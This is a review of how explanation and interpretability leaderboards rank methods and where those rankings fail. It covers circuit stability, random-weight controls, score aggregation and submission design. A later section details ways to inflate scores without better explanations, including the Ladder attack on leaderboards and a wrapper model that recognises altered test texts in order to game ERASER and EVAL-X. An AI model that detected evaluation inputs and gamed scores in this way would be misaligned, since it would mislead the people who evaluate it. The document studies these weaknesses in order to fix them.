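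Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once for GPT-2 Small on Greater-Than and collected 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit. One edge appeared in 92% of the circuits, but only 94 edges appeared in at least 30%. This is consistent with a small, fairly stable core plus other edges that appear in only some circuits. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it can't distinguish this pattern from a circuit whose most important parts keep changing, a limitation they acknowledge.

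MIB's leaderboard measures behaviour at ten circuit sizes rather than comparing lists of edges, so its scores may well be steadier than the circuits themselves. Circuit error is a different metric, but its standard deviation in the bootstrap experiments averaged about 12% of its mean, which is a reason for caution about small gaps between MIB scores. For example, the CPR scores of MIB's two EAP-IG methods on IOI with GPT-2 Small differ by less than 2%.

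### Randomised networks as a control

Repeated runs show whether a result is stable, but a stable result can still be spurious. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis appeared to show activity related to the emotions in the pictures, because the neuroscientists had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten in every 200 tests on pure noise come out positive.

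Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that explanation methods need a similar check. They replaced all the weights in BERT, a language model, with random ones and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

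Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network scrambles the words in a sentence without erasing them, so its activations still differ between "awful" and "superb", and a probe can learn the difference. The probe finds real information about sentiment, but its success doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment.

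They therefore propose running the same method on the same architecture with random weights and checking whether the trained network does better. Suppose a probe classifies 85% of reviews correctly on the trained network, 35 points more than the 50% expected from guessing. If probes on randomised networks average 70%, training accounts for only 15 of those points. If the trained network beat all of 19 randomised networks, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. The researchers report that their own test of this kind removed some false discoveries from probing and made the remaining effects much smaller.

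A researcher can also randomise one block of the network at a time, rotate its internal activations at random, or use a partly trained copy. Each control rules out a different explanation for the score. For example, if a featurizer finds the carry in addition just as well after the researcher randomises the middle layers, its score is not evidence that those layers compute the carry.

The random baseline in OpenXAI keeps the model and replaces the explainer, which shows whether an explainer beats guessing. Randomising the network instead shows whether the explainer's result depends on anything the model learned.

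The random-weights control suits some leaderboards better than others. A network with random weights still computes a function, and vanilla gradient describes that function's slopes correctly. PGI measures how well an explanation matches the model, whatever the model does, so a good PGI score on such a network would not be a false positive. For feature attributions, it is more useful to check whether the explanation changes when the weights do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and others in which some heat maps still looked plausible after the weights were randomized. An explainer that behaves like this would probably mislead people about trained models too.

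*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes this control as a low bar. A trained network may contain two separate pathways, each enough to produce the right answer. A method that always found the first would have an average overlap of 1.00 across bootstrap samples and would find nothing similar in a randomised network. Calling that pathway the mechanism would still be wrong, because another method could produce equally strong results for the second. Distinguishing them takes further experiments, such as disabling both pathways together.

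### What an entry has to publish

To let someone else rerun an entry and find out why a score has changed, its authors would need to publish:

- **The data:** the exact files, the number of rows, the rescaling and encoding of features, and the identity of every row in the training set and the scored sample.
- **The model:** the weights themselves, the training code, and the rule that selected the final weights.
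- **The output being explained:** a probability or a raw score, and whether the class is fixed or is the one the model predicted for each input.
- **The explainer:** its code, the version of every library, and all its settings, including those left at their defaults.
- **The metric:** its code and formula, the fill-in value or noise size, the range of K, the normalisation, the use of signed or absolute values, and whether high or low scores are better.
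- **Randomness:** the seeds, when the software resets them, and the number of repeated runs.
- **Raw results:** every explanation and its individual score, so that others can apply a corrected metric without running the explainer again.
- **Variation:** the spread of scores across retrained models, resampled data and reasonable settings, reported separately. For circuits, this includes the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples.
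- **Controls:** the scores of a random explainer and, for claims about what a model has learned, the results on randomised networks.
- **The benchmark's version:** a release number and date, with a list of changes since the previous release.

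## Ranking, submission and upkeep

The ranking of methods on a leaderboard depends on the rule used to order their scores. OpenXAI has no overall score, so visitors choose the order themselves by sorting each leaderboard by any column. Agarwal and colleagues published a snapshot at launch that shows four explainers on German Credit. Gradient times input ranks second on PGU and last on sign agreement.

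### From scores to a ranking

An organiser who wants a single list has to combine the columns. Suppose three explainers have these invented scores out of 100, where higher is better:

| Explainer | Faithfulness | Stability | Agreement with a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 | 68 |
| B | 50 | 83 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 50 |

Each explainer leads one column, so sorting by a single column can put any of them first. Combining the columns doesn't settle the matter:

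| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.0 | 67.7 | 73.3 | C |
| Average after rescaling each column from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 | A |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.33 | B |
| Keep every explainer that no other beats overall | Stays | Stays | Stays | None |

C wins on the plain average because the faithfulness scores span 50 points and the stability scores only 10. Rescaling removes that advantage, and some rescaling is hard to avoid when the columns have different units, as PGI and the logarithmic stability scores do. Average rank ignores the size of the gaps, so B's two-point lead over A on agreement counts as much as its ten-point lead on faithfulness.

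Under the last rule, an explainer drops out only if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The remaining explainers form the Pareto front. This rule needs no weights, but it may eliminate no explainers, and adding metrics makes it less selective. In OpenXAI's snapshot, SmoothGrad beats gradient times input on all five faithfulness columns. When relative input stability is added, gradient times input returns to the front because its score was closer to zero, which OpenXAI counted as better at the time.

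Adding a fourth explainer, D, with scores of 30, 30 and 45, changes the winner under the rescaled average, even though D is the worst on every metric. B now scores 0.74, A 0.70 and C 0.68. D's stability score of 30 widens that column's range from 10 points to 60, so A's seven-point lead over B shrinks from 0.70 to 0.12 after rescaling. An organiser can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example with the random baseline at 0 and a perfect score at 1.

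The order of A, B and C by average rank doesn't change when D arrives, because D comes last everywhere. The order can change when a newcomer lands between two existing methods. If someone entered two slightly worse copies of A, both would land between A and B on stability and push B from second place to fourth. B's average rank would rise to 2.33, and A would win with 2.00. Near-copies are common on real leaderboards, which often list several variants of one method, as MIB does with edge attribution patching (EAP).

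The kind of average matters as well. These are the ranks out of 17 that Klein and colleagues give two explainers on their six stability metrics for images:

| Explainer | Ranks | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1, 1, 13, 11, 12, 12 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| Occlusion | 15, 14, 2, 8, 7, 8 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

Integrated Gradients leads on mean rank but is well behind on median rank. The last three ranks in each row come from RIS, ROS and RRS, which differ only in their denominators. If those three together counted as one metric, Integrated Gradients would lead on both mean and median.

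An ordered list ranks one explainer above another even when the difference between their scores is noise. Organisers could give explainers a shared rank when the gap between them is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but these ties can overlap. With scores of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78 and a smallest reliable difference of 0.05, the middle explainer ties with both of the others, although the top one reliably beats the bottom one. Organisers could avoid deciding which explainers tie by showing each score with an interval and leaving out the rank.

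### Functional tests in Compare-xAI

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) aims to give non-experts a single number for each explainer. The number is based on functional tests, which in software engineering check whether a program does what its users need, without looking at its code. Each test consists of a dataset, a model and a pattern that the explanation should show.

One test uses a model that outputs 80 when a patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. The two symptoms play identical roles, so they should get equal importance. An explainer scores 1 if they do and 0 if their importance differs by more than one unit. In a companion test, a cough adds another 10 to the output, so it should come out as more important than the fever.

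The tests check patterns instead of exact values, so two explainers can give different numbers and both pass. This partly avoids the problem with OpenXAI's answer key, which favours explainers that report slopes. Belaid and colleagues also exclude any test for which two opposite explanations could both be correct, and any that checks the same requirement as another test. They take all their tests from earlier papers.

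The proof of concept covers more than 16 explainers and 22 tests. It groups the tests into five categories: fidelity to the model, fragility under deliberate attack, stability, simplicity, and stress tests with large inputs. The final "comprehensibility" score is the average of the five category scores. Belaid and colleagues assume that each failed test means extra work for a user who wants a correct explanation, but no people took part in the evaluation.

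Averaging by category gives the tests unequal weights. The paper's sample list has six fidelity tests and one fragility test. If each category score were a plain average of its listed tests, the fragility test would make up 20% of the final score and each fidelity test about 3%.

Explainers are also scored on different sets of tests. On average, each is eligible for only 12.3 of the tests, because many work only with certain kinds of model. An explainer that is ineligible for a hard test is not counted as failing it, so its average score can be higher than that of a more versatile explainer.

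The final scores are close together, with half of the explainers between 0.70 and 0.85. Belaid and colleagues run each test once, with default settings and no fixed random seed, to reproduce what an inexperienced user would do. They argue that averaging over many tests keeps the result stable, but they report no error bars, so readers can't tell whether a gap of 0.02 would appear again in another run. The single score also hides large differences between categories, with an average gap of about 72 percentage points between an explainer's best and worst.

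Compare-xAI handles running time better than most leaderboards. Its website plots each explainer's final score against its running time and marks the Pareto front, so users can still see fast explainers that score slightly lower. Users can also filter the list by the type of model they have and the explanation they want, then open a report of the tests each explainer failed.

### Who runs the code

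To enter a new explainer on the OpenXAI leaderboard at launch, a researcher ran it on the published data and models, then filled in a form with a link to the code, a summary of the method, and the average and standard error for every metric. The OpenXAI team checked the code and results before adding the explainer.

This check should catch invented or mistyped scores. It can't catch a mistake in the metric, because the entrant and the team use the same metric code, and the odd scores in OpenXAI's first version suggest that it had such mistakes. The check also doesn't cover the transfer of results to the website. In the German Credit snapshot, the ROS column contains the numbers that the paper's table lists under RRS.

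Entrants to MIB submit the output of a method instead of its code. For the circuit leaderboard, they upload either nine circuits for each pairing of model and task, ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the network, or one file of importance scores from which the software builds the nine circuits. For the causal variable leaderboard, they upload a featurizer, its inverse and the positions of the features that supposedly hold the variable. The software then scores the upload on a private test set.

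Arad and colleagues report that the private sets for indirect object identification (IOI), addition and subtraction have 1,000 examples each. The private IOI sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. The private set of colour questions has only 50 examples. It makes tuning a method to the test harder, but its scores are imprecise, since an accuracy of 80% on 50 independent examples has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

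Because entrants upload circuits, the organisers don't have to run slow discovery methods, but they can't confirm how an entrant found a circuit. They would score a circuit refined by hand the same way as one from an automatic method. They also can't measure running time or apply the method to another model.

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proposes a platform that runs entrants' explainers on its own system. It comes from the group behind XAI-TRIS, the benchmark of tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds. An entrant chooses a dataset, downloads its training and validation images and a pre-trained model, and puts the explainer's code into a template. After testing the template locally, the entrant uploads it. The platform runs the code in an isolated container on hidden test images, compares the explanations with the hidden answer key and updates the leaderboard.

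| | OpenXAI at launch | MIB | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant provides | Code and scores | Circuits or featurizers | Code |
| Organisers run | The code, to check the scores | The metric | The explainer and the metric |
| Test data | Public | Private | Private |
| Organisers could rerun the method on a new model | Yes | No | Yes |

EXACT's design gives the organisers the most control but also the most work, because they pay for all the computing and have to run strangers' programs safely. Clark and colleagues describe the platform as an early prototype and list security for public hosting as one of the features still to be added.

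The paper reports no outside entries and no new ranking. The team had tried the prototype only on XAI-TRIS, and the first scores on the leaderboards come from its own earlier studies of up to 16 explainers. In one of these, the XAI-TRIS study, popular explainers often did no better than random noise. In another, networks had to distinguish round from irregular artificial lesions added to brain scans of healthy adults. Explanations were better when the networks had more pre-training, and when that pre-training also used brain scans. An explainer's place on such a leaderboard therefore depends partly on how the organisers trained the model.

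### Four teams and ten methods

MIB's design had its first public trial in the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, which opened on 14 May with a deadline of 1 August. Four teams entered ten methods.

Three of the circuit entries were ensembles by Mondorf and others. One averages the edge scores from three versions of EAP. Another uses the scores from EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. The third, a hybrid, averages the scores from all four methods. On IOI with GPT-2 Small, the hybrid has a circuit performance ratio (CPR, higher is better) of 2.43, compared with 2.30 for the best baseline, exact edge patching. Its lead is larger on IOI with Qwen-2.5 (1.88 to 1.63) and smaller on the colour questions with Qwen-2.5 (1.19 to 1.16).

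A team led by Nikankin improved the choice of edges instead. They resampled the training data, discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples, and used an optimisation program to build the circuit from the rest. Their entry often has the best or nearly the best circuit-model distance (CMD, lower is better). On the colour questions with Llama-3.1, however, its CMD is 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues don't explain this result. The task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few for resampling to separate stable edges from unstable ones. But the entry scores 0.07 and 0.08 on the same questions with the other two models. A faulty upload is also possible.

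Arad and colleagues' table lists five circuit entries (the best from each team and the variants of the ensemble) and covers eleven pairings of model and task. Of the 55 possible CPR scores, 34 are missing, and four of the five entries have scores for only three pairings.

The treatment of these gaps can reverse a ranking. This table averages the published CPR scores in three ways:

| Treatment of missing scores | Hybrid ensemble | Nikankin and others | EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) |
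|---|---|---|---|
| Average whatever is there | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| Count missing scores as zero | 0.50 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Use only the three pairings that all have | 1.83 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

Averaging only the submitted scores rewards entrants for skipping pairings on which everyone scores low. Nikankin's entry leads the baseline by 0.18 on this average, but by only 0.06 on the nine pairings that both cover. Counting missing scores as zero treats a method that nobody ran as one that failed completely. Comparing only shared pairings is fairer, but here it discards eight of the eleven pairings and every model larger than half a billion parameters. An organiser could require entrants to complete a small core set of pairings, rank only on that set, and make the rest optional.

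Arad and colleagues caution that a missing score doesn't necessarily mean a method is too slow, since a team may have lacked memory or lost access to its graphics cards before the deadline. Software problems may also explain some missing scores. Only one circuit entry has any ARC score, and the leaderboard's file history on Hugging Face, which hosts it, includes a fix for ARC submissions dated about 2 August, the day after the deadline.

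The organisers did not measure how much computation each method used, which makes the hybrid's result hard to judge. The hybrid runs three versions of EAP as well as edge pruning, so it must use more computation than any of its parts. It could still use less than exact edge patching, which needs a separate run for each of GPT-2's 32,491 edges. If entrants reported the number of passes through the network, readers could compare methods without correcting for different hardware.

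Many scores in some of the other columns are nearly tied. On IOI with GPT-2, eight of the ten methods in the CMD table score 0.02 or 0.03, while the random baseline scores 0.75. Ranking methods by that column would mostly reflect rounding errors. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

The fourth team entered two non-linear extensions of distributed alignment search (DAS). On RAVEL's questions about cities, the simpler version raised the average accuracy on Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 63% to 72% for its language. On the carry variable in the addition task, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS. The team submitted nothing for the IOI or ARC tasks or for the Gemma-2 model, so the results cover only two tasks and mostly one model.

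### Which leaderboards are still open

MIB is the leaderboard most likely to be accepting entries in 2026. Arad and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that it would remain open. In mid-August of that year, its Hugging Face page listed five contributors and 108 changes, the latest about two weeks old. The workshop series is also continuing, with BlackboxNLP 2026 due in Budapest on 28 October, but it may not include another round of the MIB task.

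It is uncertain whether EXACT ever opened to the public. Clark and colleagues planned to host it at Germany's national metrology institute. A web application on GitHub called *evalXai* matches EXACT's design. It belongs to an account named "peschenbach", and Paul Eschenbach co-authored EXACT. The application had 99 recorded changes by November 2024, and its instructions are for running the platform on one's own computer.

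The datasets have done better than the platform. Clark and colleagues were still updating the XAI-TRIS code in May 2025. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses the datasets and their evaluation software to test whether whitening, which removes correlations between features, reduces the importance that explainers give to suppressor variables. Studies like this keep a benchmark in use but don't add entries to any public ranking.

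| Leaderboard | Maintainers | Last confirmed activity | Open in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIB | The MIB team, with the shared task's organisers | November 2025 | Probably |
| EXACT | Germany's metrology institute and the Technical University of Berlin | November 2024 (platform code), May 2025 (XAI-TRIS) | Unclear |
| OpenXAI | A team based mainly at Harvard | A revision of the paper after June 2022 | Unclear |
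| Compare-xAI | Belaid and co-authors | October 2022 | Unclear |

Agarwal and colleagues promised regular updates to OpenXAI, and Belaid and colleagues promised that Compare-xAI would continuously re-evaluate its explainers. Keeping these promises depends on a few researchers, who may change jobs or lose funding. A website can stay online for years after its maintainers stop reviewing entries, so a visitor can easily mistake an old ranking for a current one. Showing the date of the last accepted entry would help visitors more than a promise of updates.

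### When the models grow old

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and MIB's other three language models date from 2024. Fixed models keep old and new entries comparable, but researchers mostly want to understand newer systems. The CPR scores for IOI give some idea of how well rankings transfer from one model to another:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
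| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | – | – |
| Isolating Path Effects | 2.24 | 0.35 | – | – |

EAP-IG-inputs scores at least as high as EAP-IG-activations on all four models, and both score higher than EAP. But exact edge patching beats them on GPT-2 and loses to them on Qwen-2.5. Isolating Path Effects, a shared-task entry by Brunello and others that scores whole paths through the network, falls from 2.24 to 0.35, not far above the random baseline's usual 0.25. A high score on GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about a model released five years later. The models also differ in size and design, so the table can't show that age is responsible.

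When a leaderboard adds a newer model, earlier entries have no scores for it. MIB's organisers couldn't produce the missing scores themselves, because a circuit is a set of edges in one particular network and can't be applied to another. The original entrants would have to run their methods again, and many will have moved on to other work. Leaderboards that hold the code could rerun old entries, provided the code still works with current software and suits the new architecture. Grad-CAM, for example, works only on convolutional networks.

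Replacing MIB's old models with larger ones would make the benchmark more relevant, but it would probably also mean fewer entries. GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen-2.5 are the only models for which every listed circuit entry has an IOI score, partly because small teams have enough compute to run them. OpenXAI has less reason to replace its models, since a logistic regression fitted to loan data is much the same kind of model in 2026 as it was in 2022. For language models, organisers could freeze each year's set of models as a dated edition, rerun the baselines on the next set, and keep one small model in every edition so that results can be compared across years.

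## What happens when methods are tuned to the score

A public ranking encourages researchers to raise their scores, and often they do it by building better explainers. But Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A score can rise in four ways without any improvement in the explanations:

- Overfitting the test set: researchers try many versions of a method and keep the one that happens to do best on the test examples.
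- Exploiting the formula: they find a way to get a high number out of the metric whatever the explanation is.
- Training on the metric: they fit the method directly to the quantity that the leaderboard ranks.
- Narrowing: a whole field develops its methods on the benchmark's few tasks, and the gains don't carry over to others.

Training on the metric is the disputed case, because it can also be a legitimate way to find good explanations.

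### Overfitting the test set

If an entrant makes 27 equally good versions of a method, and their test scores differ only through independent noise, the best score will on average be about two standard errors above that version's true level. On MIB's 50 private colour questions, selection alone could add almost 12 percentage points. Real versions of one method tend to fail on the same questions, so the gain would usually be smaller.

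The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers from language models. The researchers found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and that the Arena let a few companies withhold the scores they didn't want to publish. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. Entrants to OpenXAI could test variants privately and withhold scores without anyone's permission, because its test data are public.

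Entrants can also learn from the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a contest in which entrants submit a list of yes-or-no labels and see how many are wrong. The attacker submits lists of random guesses, keeps those that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's examples, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, submitting 1,000 random lists would produce a vote that gets about 61% of 4,000 leaderboard labels right but still gets 50% on any other examples.

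Their defence, also called the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the entrant learns very little from small, lucky differences. With k submissions and n test examples, the attack can push the best score displayed on an ordinary leaderboard away from the true one by an amount that grows like √(k/n). The Ladder keeps the error to the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 4,000 examples, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only 1.13.

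A version of the Ladder with no settings to choose requires a new entry to beat the previous best by a margin of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the example-by-example differences between the two. If two featurizers got different results on 10 of MIB's 50 colour questions, the newer one would need at least four more correct answers before the Ladder showed any improvement.

The protection weakens if entrants cheat or the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting on small samples, which would be a concern for a test with 50 questions.

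This kind of overfitting has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, shows public scores on one part of the test data during a contest and uses private scores on another part for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt reanalysed 1,785 submissions to one Kaggle contest and found little overfitting. They also found that the Ladder would have produced almost the same ranking. They suggest that entrants who only check whether a new version clearly beats their last one unknowingly follow the Ladder's rule. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together, although the gap is large in some contests.

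In the best-known replication, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image classification benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection procedures. Researchers had been tuning classifiers to the old sets for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152, for example, ranked 21st on both versions of ImageNet. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas the later models should have lost the most if researchers had mostly been fitting the old test images. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

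This is reassuring about only one of the four problems. The new test sets used the same measure as the old ones, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a flaw in the measure. The ImageNet replication also had 10,000 images, while MIB's private sets are far smaller and OpenXAI scores each explainer on 1,000 people.

### A wrapper that recognises the test

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues tried to raise ERASER's scores without improving any explanation. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on the model's confidence in its predictions on altered texts. A film review with a tenth of its words removed looks different from an ordinary review, and so does a list of the removed words. A model that can distinguish these kinds of text can respond to each in whatever way raises the score.

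They did this with a wrapper around an existing model:

1. Run the explainer on the training texts and take the top 10% of words as each explanation.
2. Train a second model, the case detector, to tell apart full texts, explanations on their own, and texts with the explanation removed. For the altered texts, it also has to identify the label that the original model predicted.
3. If the detector reports a full text, return the original model's prediction.
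4. If it reports an explanation on its own, return 100% confidence in the predicted label.
5. If it reports a text without its explanation, return 0% confidence in that label.

The effect is easy to see on the earlier review, "Superb, never boring", with "superb" as the explanation:

| | Original model | Wrapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full review | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Confidence on "superb" alone | 0.9 | 1.0 |
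| Confidence on "never boring" | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.0 | −0.1 |

If the detector recognised the altered texts, the explanation "never" would get the same two scores from the wrapped model, so the scores would no longer depend on which words the explanation contained.

These are the results for ERASER's film reviews. The combined score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which cannot exceed 1.

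| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Combined | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Randomly chosen words scored better with the wrapper than any real explainer did without it. The wrapper improved comprehensiveness by an average of 0.59 on the film reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on the reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. It had little room to improve on the reviews because the original model was already 85.8% confident when given only the selected words.

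The models' performance on full texts did not change on either dataset. On two others it fell by up to 1.5 points, probably because the detector sometimes misclassified full texts as altered.

The metric measured the wrapped model correctly, since deleting the words did change that model's output. But the change is no evidence of how the model reads full reviews, which are the only texts a user would give it. The same problem arises with photographs, where grey holes look unfamiliar to a model, and the wrapper exploits this unfamiliarity to cheat. Hsia and colleagues discuss a proposal from *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) to train models on randomly masked copies of each text, so that altered texts are no longer unfamiliar. That should help an honest entrant, but it wouldn't stop a wrapper, which could still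 recognise the altered texts.

The trick requires control over the model. An entrant could use it on ERASER, which compares whole systems, but not on OpenXAI, which fixes the model's weights. Even with fixed weights, some formulas can still be exploited, since a method that gives every input the same explanation gets a perfect stability score.

Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a metric that other researchers had designed to prevent cheating. In some systems, one part selects a few words and another part predicts the label from those words alone. The selection itself can give away the label, for example if the first part selects a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X is meant to detect this by testing whether a separate evaluator model, trained on randomly masked texts, can predict the label from the selected words. The evaluator could not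 do so from a full stop alone.

The simplest attack selects the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted label in the training data. It uses the model's prediction but otherwise ignores the model. With ten words per review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full texts. That was close enough to pass the threshold for detecting a cheat. With 100 words, the two accuracies were almost equal. A second attack searches for a word that makes the evaluator give the desired answer. Keeping the evaluator secret would not fully prevent this, because entrants can train imitations of it and combine the imitations' predictions by vote. With 50 words or more, the imitations were good enough for this attack.

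The attack on EVAL-X is less damaging than the one on ERASER because EVAL-X is meant to test evidence for the label, and words typical of positive reviews, such as "superb", are often good evidence that a review is positive. However, the selected words still don't show how the model reached its prediction.

Hsia and colleagues conclude that these metrics are "not suitable to function as benchmarks". They regard optimising a score within the rules as the purpose of a benchmark, but they say serious efforts to raise the score must bring about the improvement people want, as efforts to reduce ImageNet error did for computer vision. ERASER's organisers could ban wrappers, but a single network could learn the same behaviour during training, with no separate detector for a reviewer to find.

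### Training on the metric

If a high comprehensiveness score is what makes an explanation good, researchers could search directly for the highest-scoring explanation instead of using LIME or SHAP. Zhou and Shah (2022) did this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. Their search ranks a sentence's words from the top down. At each step, it tries every remaining word in the next position and keeps the 100 partial rankings with the best scores so far.

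Zhou and Shah tested it on a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, with comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as the target. The first two rows below are the targets, and the rest are measures the search didn't use. For the last two, they inserted a sentence that determined the label, retrained the model, and counted how many of the inserted words each explainer ranked at the top.

| Measure | Search | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion |
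|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.740 | 0.682 | 0.612 | 0.509 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Share of words removed before the prediction flips (lower is better) | 25.2% | 28.1% | 36.1% | 40.6% |
| Predictions flipped by removing the top word (higher is better) | 25.0% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 26.4% |
| Correlation with the effect of deleting each word (higher is better) | 0.438 | 0.527 | 0.369 | 1.000 |
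| Inserted words found, one class altered | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Inserted words found, both classes altered | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The search took about as long as LIME, and a faster version that kept only one partial ranking still beat LIME on the targets. Zhou and Shah say their results largely dispel the worry about Goodhart's law, and they recommend using the search.

The results support the weaker conclusion that searching for a high score did not produce bad explanations, at least on this model. But the search's clear lead on the target metrics mostly disappears elsewhere. On the paper's six tests with planted words, it did best on one, tied for first on two and trailed at least one other method on three. Someone who saw only the first two rows would overestimate its advantage over LIME.

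Occlusion's correlation is perfect by definition, because it scores each word by the effect of deleting it and the metric compares an explainer's scores with those same effects. Zhou and Shah point out that anyone can turn an explainer into a metric by measuring how far other explanations are from its own, and that explainer will then always come first. Vanilla gradient has a similar advantage on OpenXAI's agreement scores.

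MIB openly trains methods on its metric. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its features by maximising agreement with the causal model after each swap. Mueller and colleagues use the same objective to train the masks that select neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder units. Every method in their comparison except the full-vector baseline has therefore had some training on the metric. DAS has had more of this training, because it can change the features as well as choose among them.

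This can be seen as leakage from the metric into the method, because DAS is trained on the same quantity it is scored on. Its first place is therefore close to guaranteed and provides little independent evidence that the model uses the features DAS finds. The optimiser might construct a direction that changes the answer when swapped but plays no part in the model's normal computation.

The other view is that DAS did what the organisers asked, which was to find features that change the answer in a certain way when swapped. It is trained and tested on separate examples, as any image classifier is. DAS also trails masked neurons on Gemma-2 by 31% to 33% when looking for the carry variable in addition problems, so optimising the metric is not enough when the variable is hard to find or doesn't exist.

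Mueller and colleagues find it unsurprising that DAS, the method with the most supervision, does best, and they treat it as a "skyline" against which to compare the others. On that reading, the DAS score estimates how well a method can do when its training specifies what to look for. A leaderboard could make this clearer by labelling each entry with the information used to train it.

The circuit leaderboard has a milder version of the problem. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does best when it uses the same counterfactual activations as the evaluation, which looks like leakage. But using counterfactual pairs would also make the circuits better if, as Mueller and colleagues say, the pairs isolate the distinction the task is about.

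The network with a known circuit offers a partial check, because its score compares edges with an answer key and involves no patching. These are the scores for the three kinds of replacement activation:

| Activations that EAP uses | Distance from the model's behaviour on IOI, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Agreement with the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.73 |
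| Average | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Learned for the task | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual activations lose their advantage when the score doesn't use them, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from the method and the score both using them. However, results from one small network are weak evidence, and the differences in the last column may be noise.

Training a method on a target close to the metric doesn't guarantee a better score. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) has a training target that is nearly what the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures, but on the colour questions with Qwen-2.5, its CMD is 0.20, worse than the 0.07 for plain EAP.

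### Gains on familiar tasks

Methods can become too narrowly fitted to a benchmark's tasks without anyone cheating, and individual teams may not notice. Mueller and colleagues warn that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". They observe that papers on circuits tend to test one or two tasks on one or two models, which is enough to show that an idea works but not how widely. Researchers who use indirect object identification (IOI) to debug a method, choose its settings and then report its success may end up with a method specialized for finding the IOI circuit.

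MIB includes two less familiar tasks partly to check for this. The table compares EAP with its two newer variants on CMD (lower is better):

| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
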